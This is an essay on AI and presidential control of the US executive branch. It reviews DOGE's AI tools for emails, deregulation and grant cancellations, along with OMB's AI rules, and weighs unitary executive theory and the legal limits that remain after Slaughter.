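A court can usually overturn an AI agent's bad decision as an action of the agency. Compensation is harder to get. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongful acts by government employees and excludes contractors, so a person harmed by an agent would probably have to show that an employee was careless in choosing or supervising it. Criminal liability would fall on the people who gave the agent its instructions, but intent is hard to prove when many people wrote parts of them. If the president gave the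 instructions, he has broad immunity for official acts under *Trump v. United States* (2024). O'Keefe and colleagues have a strong case on this point, because agents would replace the subordinates whom a later prosecutor could most easily charge.

### The prediction that automation will weaken the president

A conservative commentary, the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, predicts the opposite, that automating the bureaucracy will make it harder to get rid of. It agrees with President Trump that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and almost impossible to fire, and notes that his administration has responded by shrinking, speeding up and automating it.

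Suppose the Transportation Department used an agent to choose which trucks to inspect, and its developers had trained it on decisions from an earlier administration. The agent would keep applying the former president's priorities, although nobody had decided to resist the new president. The new president could dismiss the Secretary, but that would not change which trucks were inspected. If the employees who understood the system had left, he might have to wait for the vendor to change it under a contract that his predecessor's appointees had signed.

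A department can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon if it has someone who knows how, whereas changing the habits of thousands of inspectors takes years. The president who installs the agents is therefore likely to gain control, but later presidents may gain or lose it depending on who can still alter the agents. A new president could test this by ordering a small change in which trucks an agent selects for inspection, then seeing how long the change takes and whose permission the department needs.

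## What federal agencies have done with AI since 2025

Many of the most disputed federal uses of AI since January 2025 began with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk ran until May of that year. DOGE staff used language models to sort employees' emails and to choose which rules to repeal and which grants to cancel. Agencies have also used AI for thousands of more ordinary purposes, and the White House has written rules for the models they buy.

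### Employees' emails

In January 2025 the administration sent federal employees an email titled "Fork in the Road", which offered several months' pay to those who agreed to resign. Rozenshtein says DOGE used Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, to review and classify the replies. Employees accepted by replying with the word "resign", so the model mostly had to count acceptances. This saved labour but gave the White House no new control over the employees who stayed.

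In February the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent another email, asking employees to list five things they had done in the past week. According to Newser's summary of an NBC News report, a language model would read the answers and determine which jobs to cut. Rozenshtein describes this assessment as something DOGE did, but NBC described a plan. The answers would have been poor evidence in any case. Many agencies told their staff not to respond, and OPM said that responding was voluntary. NBC Bay Area reported that managers at the EPA sent their staff sample answers, and similar answers would reveal little about anyone's job.

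Rozenshtein's larger worry is that the same technology could be used to look for disloyalty. Reuters reported in April 2025 that DOGE was using AI to scan employees' communications, including at the EPA, for hostility to President Trump. Ivanova (2025), in *Musk’s DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment*, notes that Reuters relied on two unnamed people. If they were right, the White House gained real control, because it could find critics who had said nothing to their managers. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer, told Ivanova that the government may always have been able to read its employees' email, but that punishing them for partisan reasons is illegal.

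### Choosing rules to repeal

In July 2025 The Washington Post (2025) obtained a DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to eliminate about 100,000 of them by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. According to the Guardian's report, archived by News Sniffer as *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*, DOGE claimed in the slides that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already used the tool to write "100% of deregulations".

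The best-documented case is at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where DOGE's AI tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of the department's regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises a Washington Post report. One HUD employee said the tool had made several errors.

Documents that the nonprofit Democracy Forward obtained under the Freedom of Information Act describe a HUD tool called SweetREX, which is probably the same system or a close relative. It takes its name from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE member who was then a third-year university student. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* sets out the procedure:

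1. The model reads each HUD regulation and recommends keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. HUD's lawyers review the recommendations.
3. HUD's staff make the final decision.

HUD formally kept control, but DOGE's instructions said that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a reason in a spreadsheet. If the model recommended deleting 600 sections and staff had time to contest only 100, the other 500 proposals would go ahead without anyone at HUD having really decided that they should. The process would then apply the president's general preference for fewer rules to sections he has never heard of. Someone could write that preference into the instructions in a sentence, without having to train a model on his speeches.

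DOGE also claimed that the tool would cut the time needed to make a rule by at least 90%. In its presentation, DOGE estimated that HUD's staff needed 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments and that the tool would need 2.4 hours. One person reading that many comments in 36 hours would have about 1.3 seconds for each. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that this work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry.

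It is unclear whether HUD has changed any rule because of SweetREX. OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025. One action can remove many provisions, so the count does not measure progress towards 100,000 repeals, but there is no sign that agencies came close to repealing half of all federal rules. Repealing a rule takes longer than choosing which one to repeal, because a repeal normally has to go through the same procedure as a new rule.

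### Cancelling grants and contracts

DOGE had a more immediate effect on grants, which an agency can cancel with a letter. Early in 2025 its staff reviewed grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities had made under President Biden. Trump had issued executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, so DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related to DEI. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the staff never defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not review or reject any of its answers. The endowment's chair signed the termination notices in April 2025.

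Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the mass termination of National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants was unconstitutional. The terminations affected more than 1,400 grants (Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*) worth over $100 million (Bloomberg Government, *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*). McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the choice of grants, though no statute gave them that power (SDNY Blog). She did not let the government blame ChatGPT, which she called its "chosen instrument".

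DOGE's use of AI to review grants is the clearest known case of AI applying a president's policy to decisions that an agency would normally make itself. It also shows how much can go wrong when a broad policy is applied to particular cases. DOGE kept a grant for a project about veterans but cancelled one about Chinese-American veterans because the model had linked the second to DEI. Trump's orders mentioned neither project, and he had no part in the decision, which depended on the model's interpretation of "DEI".

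DOGE used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs after Trump ordered a review of all of them within 30 days. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts, and experts who examined them found serious flaws, including the use of older general-purpose models that did not suit the task. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who worked on the review, said, "Mistakes are always made." AI let the White House move faster than it could have with human reviewers, who could hardly have read every contract by the deadline.

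### Drafting rules at the Transportation Department

The Department of Transportation has gone furthest towards writing rules with AI. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could draft them. According to ProPublica, which reported the plan in January 2026 from internal records and interviews with six employees, the presenter typed in keywords on a topic suggested by the audience. Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. One employee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would do the rest.

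The Transportation Department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft rule ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said at a January meeting, according to notes ProPublica saw. By then the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 attorneys, leaving fewer people to catch mistakes.

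This plan mainly saves labour, but it could also change who holds power inside the department. The department's leaders choose the subject, Gemini writes a draft, staff correct it, and OIRA reviews the result. If the engineers are slow to draft a weaker truck rule, a political appointee can have a first version that afternoon and ask them to correct it. The engineers can then no longer delay the rule by drafting slowly, though they would still know better than the appointee whether the draft was any good. Faster drafting would also shift the backlog to OIRA.

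The White House does not seem to have directed any of this. Zerzan said that Trump was "very excited" and that the department was the "point of the spear". But four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan for other agencies to write rules this way, and one thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing".

### Can the White House set how agencies' models behave?

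In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued the main rules on agencies' use of AI. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) tells agencies to remove barriers to AI, appoint a chief AI officer and list their uses every year. OMB chairs a council that coordinates their work on AI. The memorandum covers independent regulatory agencies, which Trump's 2020 order on AI had left out. Even the Federal Reserve Board cites it as a reason for publishing its *AI Use Case Inventory*.

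Agencies must also share custom AI code and models with the rest of the government, with exceptions for security, contracts and other legal limits. So if one agency built a preference model, others could easily get it. But the memorandum does not require agencies to use a shared model, and it does not change officials' existing legal powers.

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order lets agencies buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan". It gives DEI as its example of ideological dogma, so the White House has taken a side on what counts as neutral.

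The order restricts developers much more than it restricts the government. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. An agency could therefore instruct a model to favour the president's policies, and the vendor would probably not break the rule as long as users could see the instruction. A preference model could also comply if users were openly told whose views it predicted.

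OMB's guidance on the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), turns these principles into contract terms. Vendors must supply basic documents about their models and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency may ask for more, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

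These rules give the White House influence over which models agencies buy, but the White House does not write the models' instructions. It could still have considerable influence over how they behave, because a company that cannot tell what an agency will call "ideological" may train its model to avoid answers that the administration would dislike. The administration also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had listed Anthropic's Claude 25 times in their latest reports.

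Shared AI services could move agencies closer to central control. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, gave its own staff GSAi, a chatbot built on models from Anthropic and Meta. One employee called it "about as good as an intern", according to Fortune (2025). That August the agency launched USAi, a platform where other agencies can try several companies' models. Many agencies have bought commercial chatbots instead. FedScoop's *OPM makes Copilot, ChatGPT available to its workforce* reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave its whole workforce access to Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT.

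Whoever runs a shared chatbot can change its standing instructions for every user at once. OMB could probably direct agencies to add specific text to their chatbots' instructions, such as a paragraph stating the president's interpretation of a statute. Order 14215 already requires employees to follow the president's interpretations. Neither of OMB's memoranda directs agencies to add such text.

### What the official count leaves out

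In April 2026 OMB published agencies' reports for 2025, which listed 3,611 uses of AI. Of these, 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the rest were still in preparation, and agencies had retired about 9% of the total. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported the most uses, 447.

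Government Executive says the number of reported federal AI uses has grown 105% since 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 figure. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, Brookings' figures show an increase of about 50%.

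Many entries describe ordinary help with office work. Seventy are for translation. HHS's short-staffed civil rights office is testing ChatGPT to find patterns in court rulings, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

The count has large gaps as a measure of presidential control. It excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses at other agencies. Brookings notes that it also omits DOGE's uses, and HUD did not list SweetREX. An assistant that answers staff questions about ethics rules and a system that screens a whole agency's grants each count as one use. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that most descriptions are one sentence long, which is seldom enough to show who wrote a system's instructions or what happens to its output.

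Agencies labelled 445 AI uses "high-impact", which requires them to test those uses and manage the risks. Veterans Affairs has 215 of these and the Justice Department 114. The label applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, whereas the Biden administration's test also covered AI that significantly influenced one. HUD could argue that the label doesn't apply to SweetREX because staff make the final decision, even though deleting a regulation is the default. Brookings found that agencies had not supplied all the required information about risks for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation.

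### The nearest things to a preference model

As of early December 2026, no publicly known AI system predicts what the president would want and applies that prediction across agencies. The closest are two tools at HHS, which the Administration for Children and Families uses to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders on DEI. The inventory lists the data company Palantir as the vendor. Two other HHS agencies report using AI to check compliance with executive orders or other administration policies. According to Tech Policy Press, the Army confirmed that it was using a tool called CamoGPT, which reportedly searched its records for references to diversity programmes.

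Agencies use these tools to enforce what the president has already ordered, not to infer his views on anything else. Sanders and Schneier reasonably argue that people who object to the HHS system mostly object to the policy, since agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. The tools still increase control, because an agency can now check every grant where it might once have checked a few. But each agency runs its own system, and two agencies could interpret the same order differently.

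In 2026, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, suggested that AI could examine executive orders, OMB memos and other policy documents to keep the government's work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". Checking for intent would require a model to go beyond the text of the orders. Ueland did not announce a system to do this.

OMB may already have people working on a narrower version. DOGE formally ended on 4 July 2026. WIRED reported that month that Scott Langmack, who had worked on DOGE's HUD team, now describes himself on LinkedIn as OMB's executive director of "deregulation AI". If OMB ran a tool for every agency, with deletion of regulations as the default, it would apply one presidential preference across the government.

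HUD's records might show whether the White House had already begun to do this in 2025, but the department withheld more than 100 documents from Democracy Forward. It described some as "deliberative AI input", although the Freedom of Information Act has no exemption for AI. It withheld a directory of prompts under a privilege that normally protects communications with the president and his closest advisers. Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, thinks HUD probably used that privilege because the prompts involved DOGE's main office. If so, people outside HUD may have helped write the prompts before its lawyers saw any recommendations.

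## Whether AI-enabled presidential control would be legitimate

No agency is known to run a model that predicts the president's wishes, so judging this kind of control requires imagining a version that works. Henry Farrell complains in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* about people who use "feral thought experiments" to predict the near future. The thought experiment here is meant only to set aside the objections everyone would have to a system that failed. If the model predicts the president's wishes accurately and officials follow it, the remaining question is whether one person ought to have that much control over the executive branch.

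### The case for it

Rozenshtein opposes this kind of control, and he presents an argument for it to make the Supreme Court's reasoning look absurd. The Court has reasoned that the president should oversee the execution of the laws because the whole nation elects him. If that is right, Rozenshtein says, a model that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be "the apogee of democratic accountability".

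A defender can accept the conclusion, and Prakash gives reasons to do so. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part 3)* (2026) quotes at length from Prakash's February 2026 essay "Too Unitary". He argues that officials with independent discretion will often work "at cross purposes", with one department fighting climate policies while another makes stopping climate change its main goal. Voters know that candidates have policy agendas, and they will hold the president responsible for how officials use their discretion.

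Suppose voters elect a president who promised a weaker truck rule, the statute allows it, and the department's engineers delay it for four years because they think it unwise. Voters did not elect the engineers and cannot replace them. AI that exposed the delay or drafted the rule would give voters the policy they had lawfully chosen. Point of Order replies that a president's appointees are unlikely to pursue entirely different goals. That makes the benefit smaller, but it doesn't show any harm.

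Another argument is that consistent decisions are fairer. Two asylum seekers with the same story should not get different answers because different officers heard their cases. Rozenshtein concedes that automated enforcement could be "more consistent, more accurate, and more just" than the work of millions of fallible officials.

But consistency requires only a common standard, which need not be the president's preferences. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) discusses AI systems that developers would align with a statute's aims, and these would be just as consistent. The president's preferences should make no difference where Congress has specified who is entitled to a benefit. They are a plausible standard only where Congress left a choice open.

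Consistent enforcement can also make a law harsher than Congress intended. Rozenshtein points out that legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations. A system that punished every violation would remove that leniency, even though it followed the text exactly.

### What unitarians have said

No leading unitarian seems to have published a reply to the argument about AI. The Law and Technology Workshop (2025) listed Aditya Bamzai, Prakash's co-author, as the discussant for Rozenshtein's paper on 14 November 2025, but Bamzai's comments do not appear to be public.

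The closest thing to a direct response is Goldsmith's side of his conversation with Rozenshtein. Point of Order describes Goldsmith as sympathetic to the unitary executive, though he has doubts about its furthest implications. Goldsmith asked why presidential control through AI would necessarily be bad, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, and presidents have tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy since Jefferson. Rozenshtein answered that this was like asking whether one likes dictatorship, because even a good dictator has a successor. "Why dictatorship?" Goldsmith asked. He was assuming an elected president and an AI system that obeyed the law.

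Rozenshtein replied that much depended on the assumption about law, because nobody is sure how to make an AI system follow the law, and Congress may lack the power or the will to require it. He is right about the practical difficulty, but his objection applies only to lawless control. Goldsmith is more persuasive about the word "dictatorship", which poorly describes a president who obeys the courts and leaves office when his term ends.

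Rozenshtein also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of "the other guy". That test applies to every presidential power, but it matters more for one that a president can hand to a successor ready to use. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that reforms meant to make administration easier to inspect can also make it easier to manipulate after power changes hands.

Any fuller unitarian answer has to be reconstructed. The one below relies mainly on Prakash's essay and on *Sai Prakash on Slaughter and Cook*, a podcast Goldsmith recorded with him days after the rulings. Prakash was not discussing AI in either.

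A defender of unitary executive theory could argue that the Constitution says who directs officials but lets the president choose the tools, so a president who may send officials a memo may also send them software. Prakash reads Chief Justice Roberts as treating officials as the president's "hands and feet", controlled by the president's mind. In *Command and Control*, Lawson (2023) defends a version of the theory that supports the use of software even better. He argues that the power to remove officials cannot by itself give the president full control, because a strict rule for trucks would remain in force after the Secretary who signed it was removed. A model that checked the rule before the Secretary signed it would avoid that problem.

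Prakash might add that AI would change less than people fear. He told Goldsmith that *Slaughter* did not massively increase presidential power, because presidents soon gained "practical control" of independent agencies anyway, as Bednar also found. This argument does not apply well to AI, because a preference model would have most of its effect on staff far below the commissioners, and presidents now have much less control over those staff. Prakash himself expects that they would become "less resistant to presidential direction" if they could be fired at will.

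Prakash's best reply would be that the danger comes from how much power the executive branch has. The University of Virginia School of Law summarises his book *The Living Presidency* (2020) as arguing that presidents now regularly make law when they should only execute it. The Heritage Foundation's *Partisans Miss the Point by Debating the Unitary Executive* similarly warns that a president who can legislate for or against a faction will also enforce the law that way. Prakash doubts Roberts's holding that writing rules and judging cases belong at the core of executive power. He could therefore support complete presidential control of a much smaller executive branch and perhaps leave the asylum cases to ordinary courts.

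This answer is consistent, but the order of events matters. The Court has already expanded the president's control over the executive branch, and only Congress or the courts can shrink the branch itself. Prakash told Goldsmith that Congress "just can't pass anything" of consequence at the moment. If AI arrives before the branch shrinks, the president will have tight control over the large executive branch that Prakash thinks is dangerous.

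### Does friction protect liberty?

Rozenshtein asks unitarians to consider whether bureaucratic friction is "a feature, not a bug". By friction he means slack in the system, professional independence and expert dissent, which he thinks may be what prevents tyranny.

In August 1971, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, John Dean, wrote a memo about using "the available federal machinery" against the president's political enemies. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) refused to use Nixon's enemies list to choose whom to audit, even though he could have dismissed them at will. Point of Order explains that they believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully, and that the IRS had a strong norm of independence. Software that accurately predicted Nixon's wishes and had no legal safeguards would have selected his enemies for audits.

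The law professor David Driesen argues that a despotic president with sole control of the executive branch will probably use it to entrench himself. This is a serious problem for the accountability argument, which depends on voters being able to remove the president at the next election. If he can use tax audits and prosecutions against his opponents, that election may not be fair.

Critics also say that independent staff improve decisions. Officials whom Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed described career staff who noticed that a rule no longer matched current conditions, and lawyers who changed proposals to give them a sound statutory basis. Such people know things that appointees do not, and a model that screened their ideas against the president's predicted views might stop some of them from reaching anyone. But a president could require the system to collect objections before it applied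 his preferences. The argument therefore counts more against a badly designed system than against presidential control itself.

The main reply to Rozenshtein is that friction obstructs good policy too. The Army still had segregated units six years after Truman ordered it to integrate. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security, says that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a review of their disability claims, and that AI could have shortened the wait. This delay does not protect anyone's liberty. Even O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about AI removing checks on the president, accept that using AI to help him carry out his agenda would have significant benefits.

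The two sides need to argue about how often presidential orders are abusive, which orders officials' resistance stops, and how much harm or good those orders would do. As a rough illustration, suppose two of every hundred orders are abusive, and resistance stops half of those and a tenth of the rest. Resistance then blocks one abusive order and about ten legitimate ones, which is worthwhile only if an abusive order does roughly ten times as much harm as a legitimate order does good. An order for politically motivated tax audits probably does that much harm. In the ordinary handling of benefit claims, abusive orders are presumably rarer and delay does more harm.

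Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation suggests that critics should defend officials' refusal of orders they have good reason to think unlawful, rather than bureaucratic friction in general. Refusing only those orders could stop the same abuses while blocking far fewer legitimate policies. Lost files and slow hiring do little to protect liberty. Still, such friction is hard to separate completely from principled refusal, since any delay can give a court time to act.

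### Does obeying a prediction count as obeying the president?

Rozenshtein writes in his workshop abstract that the executive branch would think "with the President's mind". That phrase blurs the difference between predicting a decision and making one. Even if a pollster could predict exactly how a county will vote, nobody would let the pollster cast its ballots. The president has authority because people actually voted for him. Someone who defends presidential control on that basis cannot easily treat a choice the president would have made as one he did make.

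A defender of AI-enabled control can answer that subordinates have always had to guess what the president wants. Neomi Rao, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in 2014 that what matters is the "possibility of control", whether or not the president controls each decision. On this view, an AI model's answers count as the president's if he chose to use the model and can overrule it.

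This answer is reasonable where the president has ordered officials to follow the model and has the legal power to give that order, because they are then obeying him. Each of the model's answers has about the same standing as an instruction from a deputy, who may be mistaken about what the president wants.

The president must actually be able to exercise control, though. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that AI agents move the gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who design and configure the agents, rather than closing it. If the president never approved the model's settings and has no practical way to learn its decisions, officials who follow it are obeying whoever chose the settings. An official who doubts a deputy's instruction can ask someone more senior to review it, and she would need a similar way to question the model's instructions.

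### Can voters judge millions of decisions?

Even a model that perfectly reproduced the president's preferences might not reproduce the voters'. Suppose five voters choose between candidates A and B, who disagree on three issues. Each voter weighs the issues equally and supports the candidate they agree with on at least two.

| Voter | Truck rules | Wetlands | Asylum | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
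| 1 | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |

Candidate B wins by three votes to two, although on each issue three of the five voters prefer candidate A's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If an AI system carried out B's preferences perfectly, the majority would get a policy it opposes on all three issues. Resistance from officials would not solve the problem, since there is no reason to expect their preferences to match the majority's. But the example shows that a president's victory is weak evidence that voters support any particular decision.

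Berry and Gersen propose electing separate executives for separate areas of policy, as many state and local governments do. They argue that the usual reasons for a single executive, such as accountability and uniformity, support this arrangement. Calabresi and Terrell (2009), in *The Fatally Flawed Theory of the Unbundled Executive*, answer that voters are better informed when they can focus on one official. Berry and Gersen concede that beyond some point extra executives would be too burdensome to monitor and coordinate. Prakash, who thinks the country is better off with a single executive, told Goldsmith that people do not regard states with several executives as dysfunctional. *Folk Theories and Constitutional Values* uses the supposed link between a unitary executive and democracy as an example of how judges can go wrong by relying on an incomplete theory of how institutions work.

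Voters can still hold a president responsible for some decisions he never saw. If asylum approvals fall by half, or disability claims take a month instead of a year, people can notice and vote accordingly. A president who had installed a working model could no longer blame disobedient staff. But if the model gets one kind of claim wrong in one state, too few people will know about it to affect an election, so the affected claimants need a written explanation and a way to appeal.

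The president might also blame the software. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the people in the institution remain responsible, but that officials can use AI to obscure who is responsible. Judge McMahon rejected that excuse when DOGE blamed ChatGPT for its choice of humanities grants. Voters may be easier to persuade because they do not see the prompts.

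Some decisions should not depend on elections. A disability claimant is entitled to a decision based on the evidence, whatever most voters think of people who claim benefits. In *The Unitary Executive and the Due Process State*, Bremer and Eskridge (2026) argue that a unitary executive must coexist with fair adjudication, because the president's duty to execute the laws includes the laws that provide for fair adjudication.

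### Does a right to command make perfect command desirable?

The Constitution lets the president pardon almost anyone convicted of a federal crime, but that doesn't mean he should pardon them all. Likewise, a power to direct officials doesn't mean he should make all their decisions. Point of Order quotes Prakash's summary of the unitary executive theory in four principles. All four concern what power the president has and whether Congress can take it away, not whether he should use it to decide everything.

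Founders who supported a strong president did not want him to use every power to the full. Madison defended the president's power to remove officers in 1789, but he said Congress could impeach a president for "the wanton removal of a meritorious officer". In *Federalist* No. 76, Hamilton hoped the Senate would discourage presidents from nominating people pliant enough to be "the obsequious instruments of his pleasure". A supporter of unitary executive theory can therefore oppose a preference model as an unwise use of a lawful power.

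However, many unitarians also defend the theory by its results, which makes AI harder for them to set aside. Chief Justice Taft admitted in a private letter in 1925, while the Court was considering *Myers*, that the First Congress might have decided the removal question "either way". He added that his experience as president had convinced him it would be a mistake to change the answer. Sunstein and Vermeule think the modern theory rests largely on "emphatically present-day concerns and fears" about unelected officials. Anyone who supports the theory because it makes government accountable should take seriously any evidence that near-total control makes it less accountable. A unitarian who relies only on original meaning can ignore that evidence, but has given no reason to think AI-enabled control would be good.

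Rozenshtein's argument has a similar weakness. He suggests that the dangers of AI may require courts to reject the strongest versions of the theory, but new dangers do not change what Article II meant in 1788. His conclusion follows only if judges may choose between readings of the Constitution partly by how well they would work today. Bernstein and Rodríguez openly accept that approach, while a strict originalist would reject it.

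### Constitution, facts and values

Some of the disagreements over whether AI-enabled presidential control would be legitimate are about facts. Rozenshtein was therefore too quick to tell Goldsmith that the argument eventually "just collapses into" a person's views on the unitary executive and democratic theory.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| May Congress stop the president from directing officials through software? | Constitution | A Supreme Court ruling on directive authority |
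| May judges consider modern consequences when they interpret Article II? | Constitution | Argument about how to interpret the text |
| How often do officials stop abuses, and how often do they block lawful policy? | Facts | Records of orders that officials refused or delayed, with their reasons |
| Do voters notice what agencies do and blame the president for it? | Facts | Studies of how votes change after agencies' decisions change |
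| How much lawful policy is it worth losing to prevent one abuse? | Values | Judgement about the harms on each side |
| Does democracy mean carrying out the winner's programme, or continued bargaining among the president, Congress and the civil service? | Values | Argument about what elections are for |

Evidence about how officials use their freedom to resist would probably change the most minds. If officials mostly block lawful policy, Rozenshtein's case for friction is strong only in areas where abuse would be especially dangerous, such as tax enforcement, prosecution and the military. If they regularly stop abuses, Prakash will have difficulty defending his claim in "Too Unitary" that the unitary executive is "scarcely terrifying".

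## Legal limits that remain and limits that have been proposed

Chief Justice Roberts wrote near the end of *Slaughter* that the president "is not all powerful", and he cited three cases that the executive had lost. In 1866 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a military commission could not try Lambdin Milligan, a civilian, while the ordinary courts were open. In 1952 it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress, and in 1974 it made Richard Nixon hand over his White House tapes. None of these limits depended on officials' willingness to obey the president, so they would remain even if obedient AI agents replaced those officials.

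Congress still writes the statutes that define what agencies may do. If a statute fixes a braking distance for trucks, the Transportation Department cannot relax it, even if an AI model predicts that the president would want it to. Congress also decides what agencies may spend, and the Senate confirms principal officers. Agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they make rules, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural requirements of this kind.

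### Repealing a rule on a model's prediction

Suppose the Transportation Department asks a preference model about its strict truck rule, and the model predicts that the president would want it repealed. The department would normally have to do the following:

1. **Propose the repeal.** It publishes a notice that explains its legal authority and the data it relies on.
2. **Take comments.** A safety group might submit crash records, for example, and the department must answer the significant objections.
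3. **Give its reasons.** It publishes a final decision that connects the evidence to the repeal.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

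The record for the truck rule would therefore need evidence about how often brakes fail, what the equipment costs and whether a weaker rule would work. It should also address companies that have already bought the equipment. The model's prediction provides none of this, though it could matter if the evidence supported either choice, because courts accept that administrations have different priorities. The department would still have to defend the repeal under the statute.

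The department might have a second model write a safety justification for a decision it had already made. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But challengers would first have to discover what had happened. Agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the record they give a court, and they would probably treat the model's prediction as part of those deliberations.

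These duties have other gaps. An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", and in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use that exception where they lawfully could to repeal rules they considered plainly unlawful. The department could also keep the truck rule but stop enforcing it, and as Rozenshtein notes, the Court presumes that judges cannot review decisions not to enforce. The Act does not cover the president, so challengers could not use it against a decision that Congress gave to him personally.

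The procedures also take a lot of time and work. Nicholas Caputo, a law professor, gives an example in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in a recent air pollution standard, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

### What Congress could do after *Slaughter*

Congress could take back some of the power it gave to independent agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could also abolish the agencies or divide their work among others. Congress could change the statutes to require Senate consent for more inferior officers, and the Senate could refuse to confirm nominees.

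Congress could also make it harder for a commission to act without members from outside the president's party. Suppose a commission has five seats and one party can hold no more than three. If the statute required four members to be present, the commission could not act after a president dismissed both opposition members. Requiring four votes would also mean that the president's three allies needed an opposition member's agreement. Congress would have to specify four votes rather than a share of the sitting members, such as 80%, because the three allies could meet that threshold alone once the opposition members were gone.

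These rules would slow or stop a commission, which suits a president who wants it to do nothing. They would also be useless at the Transportation Department, which has a single head. A unitarian could object that the four-vote rule lets someone who disagrees with the president block the use of executive power. The president could dismiss that person but would still lack a fourth vote until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The objection is weaker against a requirement that four members be present, because that rule doesn't let one member block the president's policy by voting against it.

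In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Justice Gorsuch warned of a "ratchet effect" when Congress tries to take back power it has delegated. Congress can delegate a power with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, but taking it back over his veto requires two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Congress can still withhold money, but a president can veto spending bills too.

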